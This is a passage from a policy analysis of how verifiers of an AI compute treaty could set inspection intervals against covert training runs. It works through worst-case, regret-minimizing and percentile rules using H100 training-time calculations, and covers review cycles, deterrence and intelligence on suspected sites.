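A verifier that has no confidence in any probabilities, especially for a kind of training run that nobody has observed, can choose the allowance whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This works well if the treaty's legal limit defines the forbidden run. To reach a limit of 5×10^25 FLOP, 10,000 H100s need at least 58.5 days in 16 bits or about 29 days in 8 bits. If the total allowance is shorter than that, the verifier can stop every possible run.

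For 16-bit training, if s were 1/1,000 of L, the best allowance under the distribution with a fixed limit would be about 111 days. Planning for the worst therefore gives up about 52 days, worth roughly 5% of L, which is a moderate sacrifice for a guarantee that does not depend on the distribution. Minimising regret, the difference between the actual result and the best result with perfect foresight, also gives 58.5 days as long as the days saved by waiting longer are worth less than L.

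If an uncertain capability target defines the forbidden run, there is no shortest training time to plan for. A compromise is to compare several plausible distributions and plan for the least favourable. With s again at 1/1,000 of L, the results vary widely:

- If the FLOP requirement is uncertain by a factor of three and the inputs are independent, the best allowance is 40 days.
- If the inputs are perfectly correlated, it is 17 days.
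- If the FLOP requirement is uncertain by a factor of ten, it is about three days.

No verifier with a 30-day response could meet the last two. In the factor-of-ten case, the response time alone gives the run a 9% chance of finishing first, and each day spent on detection adds 0.37 percentage points. Frequent inspections are still worthwhile in that case, but a faster response or a smaller hidden stock would help more.

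Verifiers can plan for a cheater's timing more easily than for its speed. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector with fewer visits than time periods and a violator who can count the visits. Suppose inspectors visit in four randomly chosen months out of 12, and the violation takes one month. A violator who has to act during the year has a one-in-three chance of being caught, even if it keeps count of the visits before choosing a month. Randomizing the visits gives the verifier no such protection against a model that turns out to need very little training.

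### A mixed rule with dated reviews

A verifier can set utilization and availability to the best figures that real runs have achieved, because both have limits and a record of past runs. The FLOP requirement has neither, so the verifier can instead choose an explicit percentile for it, such as the 1-in-10 value, which the analyst thinks has a 10% chance of being too high.

The table applies this rule to 10,000 H100s. Availability is 97%, and utilization is 50% of the 16-bit peak or 40% of the 8-bit peak. The FLOP requirement has a median of 5×10^25 and is uncertain by a factor of three.

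| Chance that the true requirement is lower | FLOP requirement | Training time, 16-bit | Training time, 8-bit | Windows after a 30-day response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5.0×10^25 | 121 days | 75 days | 91 and 45 days |
| 1 in 4 | 3.2×10^25 | 77 days | 48 days | 47 and 18 days |
| 1 in 10 | 2.1×10^25 | 51 days | 32 days | 21 and 2 days |
| 1 in 20 | 1.7×10^25 | 40 days | 25 days | 10 days and none |

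This rule is useful in negotiations because anyone can check the best achieved figures against published runs, so an opponent of the treaty can't keep claiming without evidence that some team could be faster. The percentile also makes the verifier's tolerance for risk explicit, which is the part Daley considers political.

The stated percentile can be misleading, however, because it applies only to the FLOP requirement. Combined with the best utilization and availability, a 1-in-10 requirement gives a 16-bit run of 51 days, but only about 2.6% of runs in the main example would be that fast. The verifier should report both the 10% and the 2.6%. Published records also omit classified projects and most of what leading companies do, so the real best utilization could be higher than 50%. Also calculating the window at 100% utilization would show how much it depends on the 50% figure.

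The percentile is still a judgement. Nobody has measured the distribution of a dangerous model's FLOP requirement, and analysts who disagree about its width will get different 1-in-10 values. The rule makes this disagreement visible but does not settle it. Widening the distribution from a factor of three to a factor of ten lowers the 1-in-10 requirement from 2.1×10^25 to 8.3×10^24 FLOP and the 16-bit training time to 20 days.

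The assumptions also need an expiry date because algorithms improve. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, the 51-day run in the table shrinks to 39 days after three months and just under 30 after six. A verifier that set its inspection interval at 21 days and waited six months to review it would have no window left by then. The verifier should therefore choose an interval short enough for the last day before the next review, when the cheater would be fastest.

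Scher and colleagues would allow the parties to change the FLOP thresholds while their treaty is in force, and Daley calls for short cycles of joint testing that the parties can revise. He contrasts this with the two decades scientists spent developing methods to verify a nuclear test ban. But each review gives the parties a chance to renegotiate the whole treaty, and they might fail to agree. A treaty could reduce this risk by automatically tightening the schedule by an agreed amount unless the review finds that progress has been slower.

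### Matching the assumption to the decision

The best achieved utilization and availability are appropriate for setting inspection intervals, because the verifier has to choose a schedule before it knows who will cheat. A few unnecessary visits do much less harm than a schedule that a competent team can beat. The interval must also fit inside the window even if the cheater starts just after a visit. Under the 1-in-10 rule for 16-bit training, that means a visit about every three weeks, or more often if the parties expect rapid progress before the next review.

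To judge deterrence, the verifier should use the speed the potential cheater expects to achieve. An experienced developer might expect 40% utilization, and a state with no such experience 20%. The verifier should also estimate what the party thinks it would gain, since a party that expects a decisive advantage might cheat even with an 80% chance of being caught. Best-case figures could mislead the verifier by suggesting that inspections deter nobody when they would deter most of the parties able to cheat.

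Neither assumption works well for judging whether a suspected run at a specific site is close to finishing. Suppose intelligence shows that a site with 10,000 H100s began training 120 days ago, and that governments would need 30 days to stop it. If the chips ran at their full 16-bit peak, a run of 5×10^25 FLOP would have finished two months ago, so intervention would seem pointless. At an experienced team's typical speed, the run would have 42 days left, so governments would seem to have time for an orderly response. The full distribution of utilization gives a 22% chance that the run has already finished, a 10% chance that it will finish during the response, and a 68% chance that governments can still stop it.

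Evidence from the site can narrow this range. Parshall's figures imply that an H100 site draws about 1.6 kilowatts per chip with cooling, so a measured 16 megawatts would support the estimate of 10,000 chips. An engineer who defected might know the utilization or the planned length of the run. This information matters more here than in routine inspections, because the next step could be sanctions or an attack. If governments assumed the fastest possible cheater, they might bomb a site that was still months from finishing and that they could have closed by negotiation.
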